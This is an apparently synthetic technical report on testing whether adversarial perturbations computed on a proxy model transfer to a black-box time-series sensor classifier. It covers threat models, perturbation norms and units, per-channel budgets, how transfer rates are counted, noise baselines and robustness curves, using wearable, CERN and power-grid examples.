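# Transfer of adversarial perturbations from a proxy model to a black-box time-series classifier, with all or only some sensor channels attacked

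## The classifier, the attacker and the proxy model

A time-series classifier assigns a class label to a window of measurements taken over time. *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020) describes how hospitals can use one to diagnose cardiac ischaemia from the several leads of an electrocardiogram, and how factories can use one to find product defects from sensor data. A small, carefully computed change to the input can make a neural network mislabel a time series, just as it can with an image, even though the signal looks almost the same to a person. The same change often works on other networks too, an effect called transfer, or transferability. An attacker can therefore compute the change on a network they own and use it against one whose weights they have never seen, so keeping a model secret does not by itself keep it safe.

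### A window of sensor readings

A wristband that recognises what its wearer is doing might contain an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, which measure acceleration, rotation and the surrounding magnetic field. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, name these three sensors as typical of activity recognition. Each sensor reports along three axes, so the wristband would record nine variables, called channels, at every time step.

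Software cuts the continuous stream of readings into windows of equal length. If the sensors take 50 readings a second, a window of 128 time steps covers 2.56 seconds of movement. The window is a table x with T = 128 rows and C = 9 columns, or 1,152 numbers. The classifier f takes x and returns one label from a fixed list, such as walking, sitting, climbing stairs or lying down. Some systems first reduce each window to summary statistics and classify those. Others use a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the time axis of the raw readings.

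*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier of the same form but different dimensions at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Its two channels are beam-loss monitors, and operators use its label to judge whether a crystal that deflects stray particles has reached the right angle. Before the network receives a window, software rescales each channel to zero mean and unit standard deviation, then pads the window with zeros to 630 time steps. A tester has to treat this preprocessing as part of the classifier, because Fink and colleagues show that a perturbation computed on the rescaled numbers may not correspond to any permitted change in the raw signal. In that case, the attack's apparent success is an artefact.

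### Perturbations and transfer

An adversarial perturbation δ is a table of the same shape as x, small by some agreed measure and computed to make the classifier err, so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). Its maximum allowed size is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon).

The perturbation δ differs from random noise because it is computed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", compared the two on images of handwritten digits. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

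An untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes to any wrong one, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. An untargeted attack is enough to spoil the wristband's step count, since "walking" can become anything else, but setting off a fall alarm requires a targeted attack that turns "walking" into "lying down". Targeted attacks also transfer less well than untargeted ones, as Sah and Ghasemzadeh found on wearable sensors. The usual transfer rate, the share of perturbed inputs that the second model misclassifies, measures untargeted success.

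The target classifier is the model under attack, whose weights and gradients the attacker cannot see. The attacker computes the perturbation on a proxy model, also called a surrogate or substitute, which they have trained or can access in full. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measures transfer with a formula. Let f be the proxy, f′ the target and X a set of representative inputs. For each x in X, the attacker computes a perturbation δ to mislead f, without using f′. Transfer is the number of inputs for which f′(x + δ) ≠ f′(x). The formula counts any change in the target's label, even if the original label was wrong. Because it gives a count, reporting a rate also requires choosing a denominator.

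Szegedy and colleagues were also the first to observe transfer between image networks. They split the 60,000 training images of the digit set into two halves and trained small networks on each. A differently built network trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of the perturbed images made for one network, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. With perturbations enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, these rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors on fewer than 3% of images. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016; published at a conference in 2017) used transfer to attack a network that the company MetaMind hosted online, which misclassified 84.24% of the perturbed images. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues,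 2019) identified only one earlier attack on a time-series classifier, against a nearest-neighbour method on a single simulated dataset. It attacked deep networks on 85 single-channel datasets and found that the perturbations transferred from one architecture to another. Work on several channels at once, including that of Sah and Ghasemzadeh, followed in 2020.

### What the attacker knows

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The final edition of March 2025 supplies the definitions for sensor classifiers. The newest version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), is a draft dated 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December. It builds on the earlier editions and, according to a NIST bulletin (2026), focuses on attacks on agentic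 systems, meaning AI that takes actions on its own.

In that edition, NIST (2025) calls an attack on a finished model's inputs an evasion attack, and one that corrupts the training a poisoning attack. Every attack on the wristband described so far is an evasion attack. NIST also sorts attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and one of NIST's examples is an attacker who has data from the same distribution as the training data.

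That last example conflicts with how papers on transfer usually use "black-box", which is to mean only that the attacker has no access to the target's weights. A proxy needs training data, and the most convenient data is the target's own. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained their proxy and their target on the same training set and called the attack black-box because the attacker had no access to the target's internal parameters. By NIST's definitions it was gray-box. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's threat model explicitly covers both shared and separate training data. The attacker, Bob, has a model trained on freely available data, and the defender, Alice, may have trained hers on the same data or on a private set. These situations are very different for Bob, so a test report that doesn't state which one applied is hard to interpret.

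### Three black-box attackers

Black-box attackers also differ in what they may do with the target before the attack.

A transfer-only attacker trains a proxy model on data from elsewhere, computes perturbations on the proxy and sends them to the target classifier once, with no chance to adjust them.

The query attacker needs no proxy. They submit inputs to the target and use its outputs to search for a perturbation directly. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes the target as an oracle, a term from cryptography for a system that returns outputs for submitted inputs and reveals nothing else. If the oracle returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only labels, the attacker can start from an input that the target already misclassifies and move along the decision boundary (the surface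 where the label changes) towards the original input. The main drawback is the number of queries, which recent methods typically keep below 1,000, according to NIST.

The mixed attacker queries the target for labels, trains a proxy on them, and then transfers perturbations from the proxy to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues used this method against MetaMind. They had the target label a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and trained a proxy on the results. Then they moved each input a short step, using the sign of the proxy's gradient for the label the target had given, so that the new points lay where the proxy's output was changing. They had the target label the new points, added them to the training set, and trained again, doubling the set each round. Proxies trained on random inputs (Gaussian noise) failed to learn. NIST's 2025 edition describes the queries in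 this work as score-based, but the paper states explicitly that the attacker saw only labels. With a refined version of the method and a simple logistic-regression proxy, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow needed 800 queries to make classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of perturbed inputs.

From here on, this report considers the transfer-only attacker. High success rates from mixed attacks do not carry over to this case, because those attacks train the proxy on the target's own labels, which a transfer-only attacker does not have. Many sensor systems fit this restriction. A wristband may never show its raw labels, and a classifier inside a factory controller may have no interface for outsiders to submit windows. Large numbers of queries are also easy to detect, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues note, while a transfer-only attacker gives the defender nothing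 to notice until the perturbed signal arrives.

### Why evaluators attack their own system

An evaluator who owns the classifier can run a white-box attack, and usually should. NIST describes the purpose of such attacks as testing a system against the worst-case adversary. A transfer test measures how much protection the owner gets from keeping the weights secret. If the white-box attack fools the wristband's classifier on nearly every window and the transferred attack fools it on only a few, secrecy provides substantial protection, at least against the proxy that the evaluator tried. If the two success rates are close, secrecy provides almost no protection.

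An evaluator cannot always run a white-box attack. The classifier's supplier may refuse to release the weights, or the classifier may have no usable gradient, as with decision trees and the nearest-neighbour methods that were long standard for time series. Using a proxy model avoids both problems. In Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow's digit experiments, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the images perturbed to mislead a logistic regression, though the perturbations were large, up to a quarter of the full pixel range.

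Adversarial testing can be worthwhile even if nobody is likely to attack. At CERN, Fink and colleagues are concerned with electronic noise and beam fluctuations rather than a human adversary, and they use attack software to look for the worst disturbance within plausible limits. Their attacks are white-box and so don't test transfer, but the motive applies to any sensor system. They also note that a gradient-based search can prove that an error exists, but finding none proves very little because the search follows the gradient and doesn't check every possible perturbation. A failed transfer test is even weaker evidence that the classifier is robust, since the proxy may have been a poor one.

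The test runs in this order:

1. Fix the target, including its preprocessing, and set aside test windows that neither model has trained on. Record the target's accuracy on them.
2. Choose the perturbation budget, with its norm and its units.
3. Write down what the imagined attacker has: whose data, which sensors, what window length, which labels. Train the proxy with that and nothing more.
4. Compute a perturbation for each test window on the proxy, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the sign of the gradient, or with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small ones.
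5. Feed the perturbed windows to the target and count its errors. Do the same with random noise of equal size, as Szegedy and colleagues did, to see how many errors come from disturbance alone.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a channel mask, a list of ones and zeros that says which channels the perturbation may change.

Reusing the target's training set at step 3 is convenient and is a legitimate test of a well-informed attacker, but it is a poor test of an attacker with no inside knowledge of the target.

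### Exposed channels and sensitive channels

The obvious channels to open in the channel mask are the vulnerable ones, but the literature often mixes two meanings of "vulnerable". A channel is exposed if an attacker could alter it, and sensitive if a small change in it changes the classifier's output a lot.

On the wristband, the exposed channels and the sensitive channels can be entirely different. A magnet near the wrist shifts the magnetometer readings without any break-in, so those three channels are exposed. If the classifier makes little use of the magnetic field when it tells walking from sitting, they are not sensitive, and the magnet has little effect on the result. The accelerometer may be sensitive but not exposed, because the classifier depends on it heavily but its readings travel over a few millimetres of circuit board inside a sealed case. Somebody who ranks channels by sensitivity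 alone will put the accelerometer first and may spend money defending a channel that no one can reach.

A channel's exposure depends on hardware, wiring and access. The nearest term in NIST's taxonomy is testing data control, the capability to add perturbations to a model's inputs once it is in use. NIST defines this for whole inputs, so an evaluator of a sensor system has to assess it for each channel. Often the evaluator has to treat a sensor's channels together, because a physical cause rarely affects only one channel. A magnet, for example, changes the readings on all three axes of a magnetometer. At CERN, a fluctuation in the beam registers on both monitors, so Fink and colleagues build each perturbation from a component that the channels share and a separate component for each channel.

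Sensitivity is a property of a model that an evaluator can compute. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, one of the methods that Sah and Ghasemzadeh use, calculates how strongly each input value affects the network's output and changes the values with the largest effect, regardless of whether an attacker could reach them. A transfer-only attacker can measure sensitivity only on the proxy. The proxy may rely on the gyroscope where the target relies on the accelerometer, in which case a mask that seems ideal based on the proxy selects the wrong channels for attacking the target.

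## Measuring the size of a perturbation and the success of an attack

A transfer test produces a result such as "with ε = 0.1, the target misclassified 28% of the windows". To interpret it, a reader needs to know the norm and unit of ε and which windows were counted in the denominator of the 28%. Researchers choose these differently, so the same numbers can describe very different attacks.

### Three norms on a window

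A norm reduces the whole perturbation to a single number. Write δ(t, c) for the change to channel c at time step t, in a window of T steps and C channels. Three norms are common in work on adversarial attacks:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single reading, max |δ(t, c)|.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ δ(t, c)²).
- The L0 norm is the number of readings that change at all.

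In *Adversarial robustness assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2022) write that in images, an L0 limit allows strong changes to a few values, an L∞ limit allows slight changes to all of them, and an L2 limit allows a mix. On the wristband's window of 1,152 readings, an L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every reading by up to 0.1. An L0 budget of 10 lets the attacker change up to ten readings by any amount. An L2 budget of 1 allows a change of 1 to a single reading, a change of about 0.03 to every reading (1 divided by √1,152), or anything in between.

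FGSM works within an L∞ budget and moves nearly every reading by the full ε. The L2 norm of its perturbation is therefore about ε√(TC), which is 3.4 for the wristband at ε = 0.1. An L2 budget of 3.4 does not keep every change within 0.1, because it also allows an attack to change a single reading by 3.4, which is 34 times the L∞ budget.

This freedom makes the L2 norm a weak guarantee on its own. Kotyan and Vargas give an example of an image altered until a person can no longer recognise it, by a change with a smaller L2 norm than turning one pixel from black to white. They recommend testing with L0 and L∞ separately, because a network's robustness can differ greatly between the two.

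For sensor data, norms also don't show which channels the attacker changed. An L0 norm of 126 could mean that the attacker altered almost all of one channel, or all nine channels for 14 time steps. The first attack needs lasting access to one sensor axis and the second needs brief access to every sensor, so the channel mask has to be a separate limit.

### Units and scaling

Most pipelines rescale the channels before classification, and ε is usually in the rescaled units. Min-max scaling maps the smallest and largest values in the data to −1 and 1. Z-scoring subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. An ε of 0.5 is a quarter of the full range under min-max scaling and half a standard deviation under z-scoring. Multiplying ε by half the range (min-max) or by the standard deviation (z-scoring) converts it back to physical units.

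Suppose one accelerometer axis on the wristband ranges from −2 g to 2 g in the training data, where 1 g is the pull of gravity, and has a standard deviation of 0.4 g. Then ε = 0.5 allows a change of 1 g under min-max scaling but only 0.2 g under z-scoring. Min-max scaling is also sensitive to outliers. If the wearer once knocked the wristband against a table hard enough to stretch the recorded range to ±8 g, the same ε would allow a change of 4 g.

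Sah and Ghasemzadeh scaled their data to [−1, 1] and set ε to 0.5 in one group of experiments and to values up to 0.9, or 45% of the full range, in others. These perturbations are large, which matters when interpreting the transfer results. In the first group, ε applied to 45 summary statistics of each window rather than to the sensor readings. An attacker who changes such statistics independently can produce a combination that no real signal has, such as a minimum above the maximum, if the 45 include both.

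A single ε for all channels makes no sense in raw units, because 0.1 g of acceleration and 0.1 degrees per second of rotation aren't comparable. Fink and colleagues point out that even when the units match, as with the two beam-loss monitors at CERN, a shared limit allows the largest change, relative to normal variation, in the channel that varies least. They therefore set a separate limit for each channel, in multiples of its standard deviation.

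The size of the budget also depends on which standard deviation the evaluator uses. Some pipelines take it from the whole training set, but the CERN pipeline recomputes it for every window. If the wristband did the same, a budget of 0.1 standard deviations might be 0.04 g while the wearer walks and 0.001 g while they sit still, which could be less than the sensor's noise.

#### Converting an L2 budget

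An L2 budget also depends on the size of the window. *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability* (Cheng, Yu and Follum, 2025) attacks networks that classify disturbances on the electricity grid of the western United States. The data come from phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current on transmission lines many times a second. The attack allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 40 on z-scored data.

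An L2 norm of 40 is a small change per value on the grid data, even though 40 is far larger than an ε of 0.5, because the perturbation is spread over many values. Each window covers 12 seconds at 30 readings a second from 40 units with four variables each, so it holds 360 × 40 × 4 = 57,600 values. Dividing the L2 norm by the square root of that count gives the root-mean-square change per value, 40/240, or about 0.17 standard deviations. The same L2 norm on the wristband's 1,152 readings would be 1.18 standard deviations per reading, about seven times as much. If the attacker confined a perturbation of that norm to one of the grid's 160 channels, the change would be 2.1 standard deviations per reading in that channel.

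*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) uses this per-value figure, ‖δ‖₂/√N, as its standard measure of distortion for images. Reporting it beside the raw L2 norm makes results comparable between windows of different sizes. Because it is an average, evaluators should also report the largest single change.

#### Budgets on the wrong side of the preprocessing

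Attack software usually perturbs the network's inputs after they have been normalised. Fink and colleagues prove why this leads to artefacts at CERN. Normalisation gives every channel in the window a mean of exactly 0. If an attacker then changes a single reading, the mean is no longer 0, so no raw signal could have produced that input.

They measured the effect with PGD on 296 test windows. Robust accuracy is the share of windows on which the attack finds no permitted perturbation that changes the label. When they attacked the normalised values directly, with one limit for all of them, measured robust accuracy was 9.5%. It rose to 76.7% when they rebuilt the candidates as raw signals, passed them through the real pipeline and discarded those that broke the true limits. A search that included the preprocessing from the start gave 79.4%. The first figure therefore made the classifier look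 much less robust than it was.

The remedy is to treat normalisation and padding as the network's first layers, so that the attack can compute gradients through them and the perturbation budget applies to the raw signal. In a transfer test, the evaluator should do this on the proxy and then send the perturbed raw signals to the target.

### Why norms from image work fit time series badly

None of the three norms depends on the order of the readings. For example, in a channel of 128 readings, one perturbation might alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 while another adds 0.1 to every reading. Both have an L∞ norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 1.13 and an L0 norm of 128. On a plot, the first turns a smooth curve into a sawtooth, while the second moves the whole curve up slightly without changing its shape.

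A small error is easier to see in a plotted time series than in a photograph, where each pixel sits among thousands of others, often in a busy texture. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) changes a single value by 37.72% in a photograph and in an electrocardiogram. The change is hard to notice in the photograph but produces an obvious spike in the electrocardiogram. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares changing one reading in a time series to changing a whole row or column of pixels in an image.

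FGSM makes this worse, because it changes every reading by +ε or −ε, however weak the gradient was. Where the sign flips from one time step to the next, the perturbation jumps by 2ε. *SWAP* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as sawtooth noise with sharp peaks that a viewer spots easily. Where the sign stays the same for many steps, FGSM produces a level shift with an abrupt edge at each end. Gu, Zhong and colleagues consider these shifts more visible than the sawtooth noise.

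The two diagnoses of what makes a perturbation visible lead to opposite limits on it. Dong and colleagues describe an earlier method that penalises differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation, which removes the sawtooth but somewhat lowers the success rate. Gu, Zhong and colleagues rewrite the perturbation as a sum of cosine waves, delete the slowest quarter and convert the rest back, which removes level shifts but keeps rapid oscillation. Combined with a second technique that concentrates the change on the most distinctive part of the signal, this reduced the L2 norm by about 17.4% at a similar success rate. They judge visibility by numerical distances, one of which is the size of the slow component that their method deletes, so their results don't show which defect people notice more.

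For many sensor systems, a perturbation should be judged by whether it could physically occur, whether it would survive preprocessing, and whether monitoring software would flag it. For example, a low-pass filter in front of the classifier would remove most of a sawtooth, and normalising each window would remove a constant shift completely because it subtracts the mean. Visibility to a person is the wrong test for these systems, since nobody looks at the raw trace from a wristband.

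*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) takes this approach for a classifier of time series from a space application. Following discussions with domain experts, it replaces the L∞ limit with disturbances that the equipment might produce. These are random noise proportional to the signal's amplitude, a slow linear drift to imitate a deteriorating sensor, a change of scale, and missing readings to imitate lost communication. Each has its own ε, such as a percentage of the amplitude or of the data points. By this standard, a slow drift is one of the most plausible perturbations, although Gu, Zhong and colleagues would filter it out.

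### Limits taken from the signal itself

An evaluator can keep a norm as the basic budget and add limits based on how the signal normally behaves. Cheng and colleagues add two such limits because they found that grid operators could notice noise even when its L2 norm was small. They state these limits for attacks that query the target, but not for their separate table of transfer rates.

The first is a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio. A median filter, which replaces each reading with the middle value of its neighbourhood, extracts a smooth signal S from the measurements, and the remainder N is treated as noise. The ratio in decibels is 20 · log₁₀(std(S)/std(N)), where std is the standard deviation. The perturbation may change this ratio by at most 1 dB. Cheng and colleagues chose this limit after finding that the ratio naturally varied with a standard deviation of 1.6 dB in 100 samples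 of about 60,000 measurements each.

One decibel corresponds to a factor of 1.12, so the noise may grow by about 12%. If the perturbation is unrelated to the existing noise and all of it ends up in N, the variances add, and the perturbation can be about half as strong as the existing noise. On a clean signal, this limit is much stricter than the L2 budget. When the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise (40 dB), it allows a rapid perturbation of only about 0.005 standard deviations per reading, compared with 0.17 under the L2 budget.

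The second limit uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It needs a kernel, k, which is a function that scores how similar two samples are. Let X and X′ be independent draws from the noise before the attack, and Y and Y′ independent draws from the noise after it. Then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where E denotes an average. If the two distributions match, samples are as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is zero. To judge whether a measured value is large, the tester pools the two sets of noise, shuffles them into two random groups, computes the MMD again and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the real one.

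Cheng and colleagues require p to be above 0.5, far above the level of about 0.05 below which statisticians usually declare a difference. Two independent recordings of identical noise would fail this test about half the time. Light perturbations should still pass easily, because the noise after an attack is a slightly altered copy of the noise before it, and a close copy normally gives a smaller MMD than random shuffles do.

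Both limits apply to the part of the data that the median filter removes. A slow drift passes through the filter and counts as signal, so neither limit restricts it much. An evaluator who expects slow disturbances needs a separate limit for them, such as a maximum drift per second.

*TSFool* also checks for a different kind of failure, in which the perturbation changes what the signal represents. If an attacker alters a window of walking until it closely resembles a window of lying down, the label "lying down" is correct. The check divides the perturbed window's distance from the average window of its original class by its distance from the average window of the predicted class, after scaling each distance by the typical spread of that class. If the ratio is above 1, the window is closer to the wrong class than to its own, and Wang and colleagues treat the attack as a partial failure.

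#### A budget based on sensor noise

At CERN, the budget comes from the instruments. Fink and colleagues examined ordinary recordings from the two beam-loss monitors and set a limit for each of the perturbation's two components:

δ(t, c) = ε_com(c) · u(t) + ε_ind(c) · v(t, c).

Here u is the shared component, which represents beam fluctuations, and v is the separate component for each channel, which represents electronic noise. The attack searches over values of u and v between −1 and 1. The shared budget ε_com is 0.10 and the independent budget ε_ind is 0.02, both in standard deviations of the channel within the window, so no reading can move by more than 0.12 standard deviations. These budgets are described in the paper as a conservative upper bound on plausible fluctuations.

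The structure of the perturbation budget matters as well as its size. A plain L∞ budget of 0.12 would let the attacker push one monitor up and the other down by the full amount at the same time, which a beam fluctuation can't do. With correct preprocessing in both cases, robust accuracy was 66.9% under the plain budget on the normalised data and 79.4% under the structured one.

An evaluator of the wristband could follow the same method by recording the sensors under normal conditions, measuring the noise on each axis, finding which axes vary together, and converting the results into the classifier's units. This budget represents accidents and faults. But a deliberate attacker with a strong magnet can exceed normal noise many times over, so for that threat the evaluator should base the magnetometer's budget on the effect of a magnet at a realistic distance.

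### What counts as a success

Evaluators use three different denominators to calculate the transfer rate, so the same perturbations, computed on the proxy under the same budget, can give different rates.

The simplest denominator for a success rate is the number of test windows. Sah and Ghasemzadeh define their success score as the number of perturbed samples that the target misclassifies, divided by the total number of samples. This includes windows that the target would have misclassified without any attack.

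Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, count only the inputs that the target classified correctly before the perturbation. The 60 networks they study, which detect manipulated images, differ in accuracy, so leaving out the errors each one already made lets them compare the damage done by the attack itself.

The third denominator is the number of perturbed inputs that fooled the proxy. If there are P of these and Q of them also fool the target, the rate is Q/P. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls this the fooling rate and describes it as the most popular measure of transfer.

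A made-up test on 1,000 windows shows how far the three measures can differ. The target classifies 900 of the clean windows correctly. After the perturbation, it misclassifies 280 windows, including 190 that it classified correctly when they were clean. The proxy misclassifies 600 of the perturbed windows, and the target also misclassifies 240 of those.

| Windows in the denominator | Number | Target's errors among them | Transfer rate |
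|---|---|---|---|
| All test windows | 1,000 | 280 | 28.0% |
| Windows the target first classified correctly | 900 | 190 | 21.1% |
| Windows that also fooled the proxy | 600 | 240 | 40.0% |

The owner wants to know how often the attack makes a correct classification wrong, and the second rate measures this best. The first overstates the harm because 10% of the windows were already misclassified before the attack.

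The third suits the study of transfer itself. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the transfer rate as a conditional probability for this reason. A joint probability, the share of all inputs on which an attack fools both models, also depends on the accuracy of the two models and on how strong the attack was against the proxy. But the conditional rate is misleading as a measure of risk. If a weak attack fools the proxy on 20 windows and the target on 15 of those, the rate is 75%, but those successes are only 1.5% of the test set.

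Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow's formula and the success rate that Dong and colleagues use both count any change in the target model's predicted label as a successful attack. This includes changes that correct an error, such as when the target first mistakes sitting for lying down and the perturbation changes the label to sitting.

Published definitions of attack success don't always match the reported scores. Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained a support-vector machine on smartphone data that classified 76.38% of clean test samples correctly, so it was wrong on about 24%. Yet they report an untargeted success score of only 7.57% for one attack on this classifier. Under their formula, the score could be that far below the clean error rate only if the perturbation had corrected most of the classifier's mistakes, which is unlikely. They probably left out samples that the classifier already got wrong,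 or counted changes of label instead of errors. Evaluators can avoid such doubts by publishing the raw counts, so that readers can calculate any of the rates.

#### Several proxies, several windows

With more than one proxy, the evaluator must also decide how to combine the results. Mamede and colleagues ran two attacks on each of their 60 detectors and tested the perturbed images on all the others. Averaged over the proxies, the success rate was 7.21% for one attack and 19.52% for the other. They then counted an image as a success if any combination of proxy and attack fooled the target. This rate was 64.48%, even after excluding proxies that shared the target's architecture or were trained on all of its manipulated training images.

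The average describes an attacker who picks one proxy at random. The higher figure describes an attacker who knows the best proxy for each image. A transfer-only attacker can't know this, so the higher figure is an upper bound for the proxies tried. The true risk lies between the two, and a report should give both.

Unlike a classifier of single images, a time-series classifier that runs continuously labels overlapping windows of a stream, so one wrong label among many right ones may do no harm. To matter, an attack has to keep the label wrong for a while. Because each reading appears in several windows, the attack has to do this with a single perturbation that stays the same as the window slides over it.

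Fink and colleagues tested this on one recording from the collimator. They computed one perturbation to mislead the classifier on consecutive windows in which the crystal was correctly aligned. The label changed smoothly to that of a weaker, unwanted alignment across the targeted region, and the rest of the recording looked the same. A single example can't provide a success rate, but it shows that errors can persist from window to window. For a fall alarm that sounds only after three consecutive windows are classified as "lying down", the evaluator should count successful runs of three.

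### Two baselines

A transfer rate should be reported with two other error rates, both measured on the same target and windows. One is the clean error rate, which is 10% in the made-up example. The other is the error rate under random noise of the same size as the perturbation.

*On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019) tested classifiers that read brain signals from electrodes on the scalp, using noise that adds either +ε or −ε to each reading at random. This noise has the same L∞ and L2 norms as an FGSM perturbation and differs only in the pattern of signs. With ε set to 0.1 on two datasets and to 0.05 on a third, where the classifiers were more sensitive to noise, accuracy stayed about the same as on clean data and in some cases improved slightly. Any large loss of accuracy under attack at those values of ε must therefore come from the pattern of signs that the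 attack computes.

PGD changes some readings by much less than ε, so noise of ±ε on every reading would have a larger L2 norm than the perturbation. The evaluator should then scale the noise to match the perturbation's root-mean-square size. The noise should also satisfy every other constraint on the attack. If two channels share a component of the perturbation, they must also share a component of the noise, and if the channel mask excludes a channel, the noise there must be zero.

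In the example, the target misclassifies 100 of the 1,000 windows when they are clean and 280 under attack. Suppose it misclassifies 115 when noise of the same size as the perturbation is added instead. Disturbance alone then accounts for 15 of the 180 extra errors, and the pattern computed on the proxy accounts for the other 165. If the target had misclassified 270 windows with noise, the attack would have gained almost nothing from the proxy. The result would then show that the classifier can't tolerate noise, which is a separate problem from transfer.

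Small differences between these rates may be due to chance. For a rate of 21.1% on 900 independent windows, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.7 percentage points. Sensor windows are rarely independent, since neighbouring ones often overlap by half and many come from the same wearer, so the true margin is wider. Repeating the noise test with several random draws takes little effort and shows how much that baseline varies.

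### A curve instead of a single budget

The success rate at one budget is a poor guide to the rate at slightly larger or smaller ones. At CERN, the classifier was correct on 93.9% of clean windows. With a shared budget of 0.05 and an independent one of 0.01, robust accuracy was 87.2%. Doubling both budgets lowered it to 79.4%, and doubling them again lowered it to 39.2%. If the true sensor noise were twice the estimate, a classifier that seemed to withstand most disturbances could therefore fail on most windows.

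The curve also makes it easier to compare two versions of a classifier. Fink and colleagues trained theirs further on perturbed windows, and its robust accuracy rose at all three budgets, to 91.9%, 86.2% and 57.8%. The gain was under 5 percentage points at the smallest budget and 18.6 at the largest, so a test at the smallest budget alone would have missed most of the benefit.

Transfer rates can change just as sharply with ε. In one of Sah and Ghasemzadeh's experiments, the proxy learned from one activity dataset and the target from another. FGSM's success score against the target was 0.11% at ε = 0.1, 0.85% at 0.25, 11.96% at 0.5 and 36.15% at 0.9. A test that stopped at 0.25 would have found almost no transfer. The score at 0.9 would be misleading if reported without mentioning that each reading could move by almost half the full range.

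*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends plotting accuracy and attack success against the budget, extending the budget until the attack always succeeds. In a white-box test, a large enough change can fool any classifier, so a curve that levels off before that point suggests a fault in the attack code. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also treats the curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness, and accuracy at a single budget as one point on it.

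A transfer curve may level off below 100% even if the code is correct, because the proxy's perturbations may point in a direction that doesn't affect the target. At very large budgets, the perturbation hides the signal, and random noise causes as many errors as the attack. The evaluator should draw the noise baseline on the same plot, so that the gap between the two curves shows how much the proxy adds over random noise at each budget.

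The evaluator can draw the curve by rerunning FGSM or PGD at each budget, or by finding the smallest change that fools the target on each window and sorting the windows by the size of that change. Maho and colleagues use the second method. They compute a direction on the proxy, then move along it until the target's predicted label changes. This requires queries to the target, which an evaluator can make even when the imagined attacker can't.

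They argue that reporting a success rate without the perturbation size can make the wrong proxy look best. A robust proxy errs only under a large perturbation, and a perturbation that large will fool any weaker target, even if its direction is poor. Using the same budget for every proxy reduces this problem, and the curve makes it visible.

Maho and colleagues compare the curve with those of two other attacks, a white-box attack on the target and an attack that uses 2,000 queries and no proxy. Their score is 1 if the transferred attack needs as little distortion as the white-box attack, 0 if it needs as much as the query attack, and negative if it needs more. Against one image classifier, the white-box attack succeeded half the time at a distortion of 0.19, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, while the query attack needed 9.7. With a randomly chosen proxy, the transferred attack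 had almost an even chance of needing more distortion than the query attack.

A transfer-only attacker can't query the classifier, so random noise is the more useful lower reference for the wristband. The white-box attack is still the upper reference, if the evaluator has access to the weights. The gap between the white-box and transfer curves then shows how much keeping the model secret reduces the attack's success at each perturbation budget.

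An evaluator should base the budget for a headline figure on the sensors and the threat. Gu, Zhong and colleagues instead raised ε until the success rate stopped improving much, at around 0.25, and ran their comparisons there. That is reasonable for ranking attack methods, but it does not show whether an attacker could produce a disturbance of that size in a real sensor.

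## Training the proxy and computing the perturbation

A transfer-only attacker builds the proxy without seeing the target, so they have to guess the target's training data, architecture, window length and scaling. Someone evaluating their own classifier knows all of these and has to decide how many the imagined attacker would guess correctly.

### Training data, architecture and preprocessing

Training the proxy on the target's own training set usually gives the strongest proxy. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) recommends this, ideally with a similar architecture and training settings, because the attack works best when the same input changes raise both models' losses.

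Training the proxy on a set that shares no windows with the target's better represents an outside attacker. For the wristband, the evaluator should split the data by wearer. Shuffling all the windows and dividing them in two would put overlapping windows from the same person's walk in both halves, so the proxy would still learn from nearly the same data as the target.

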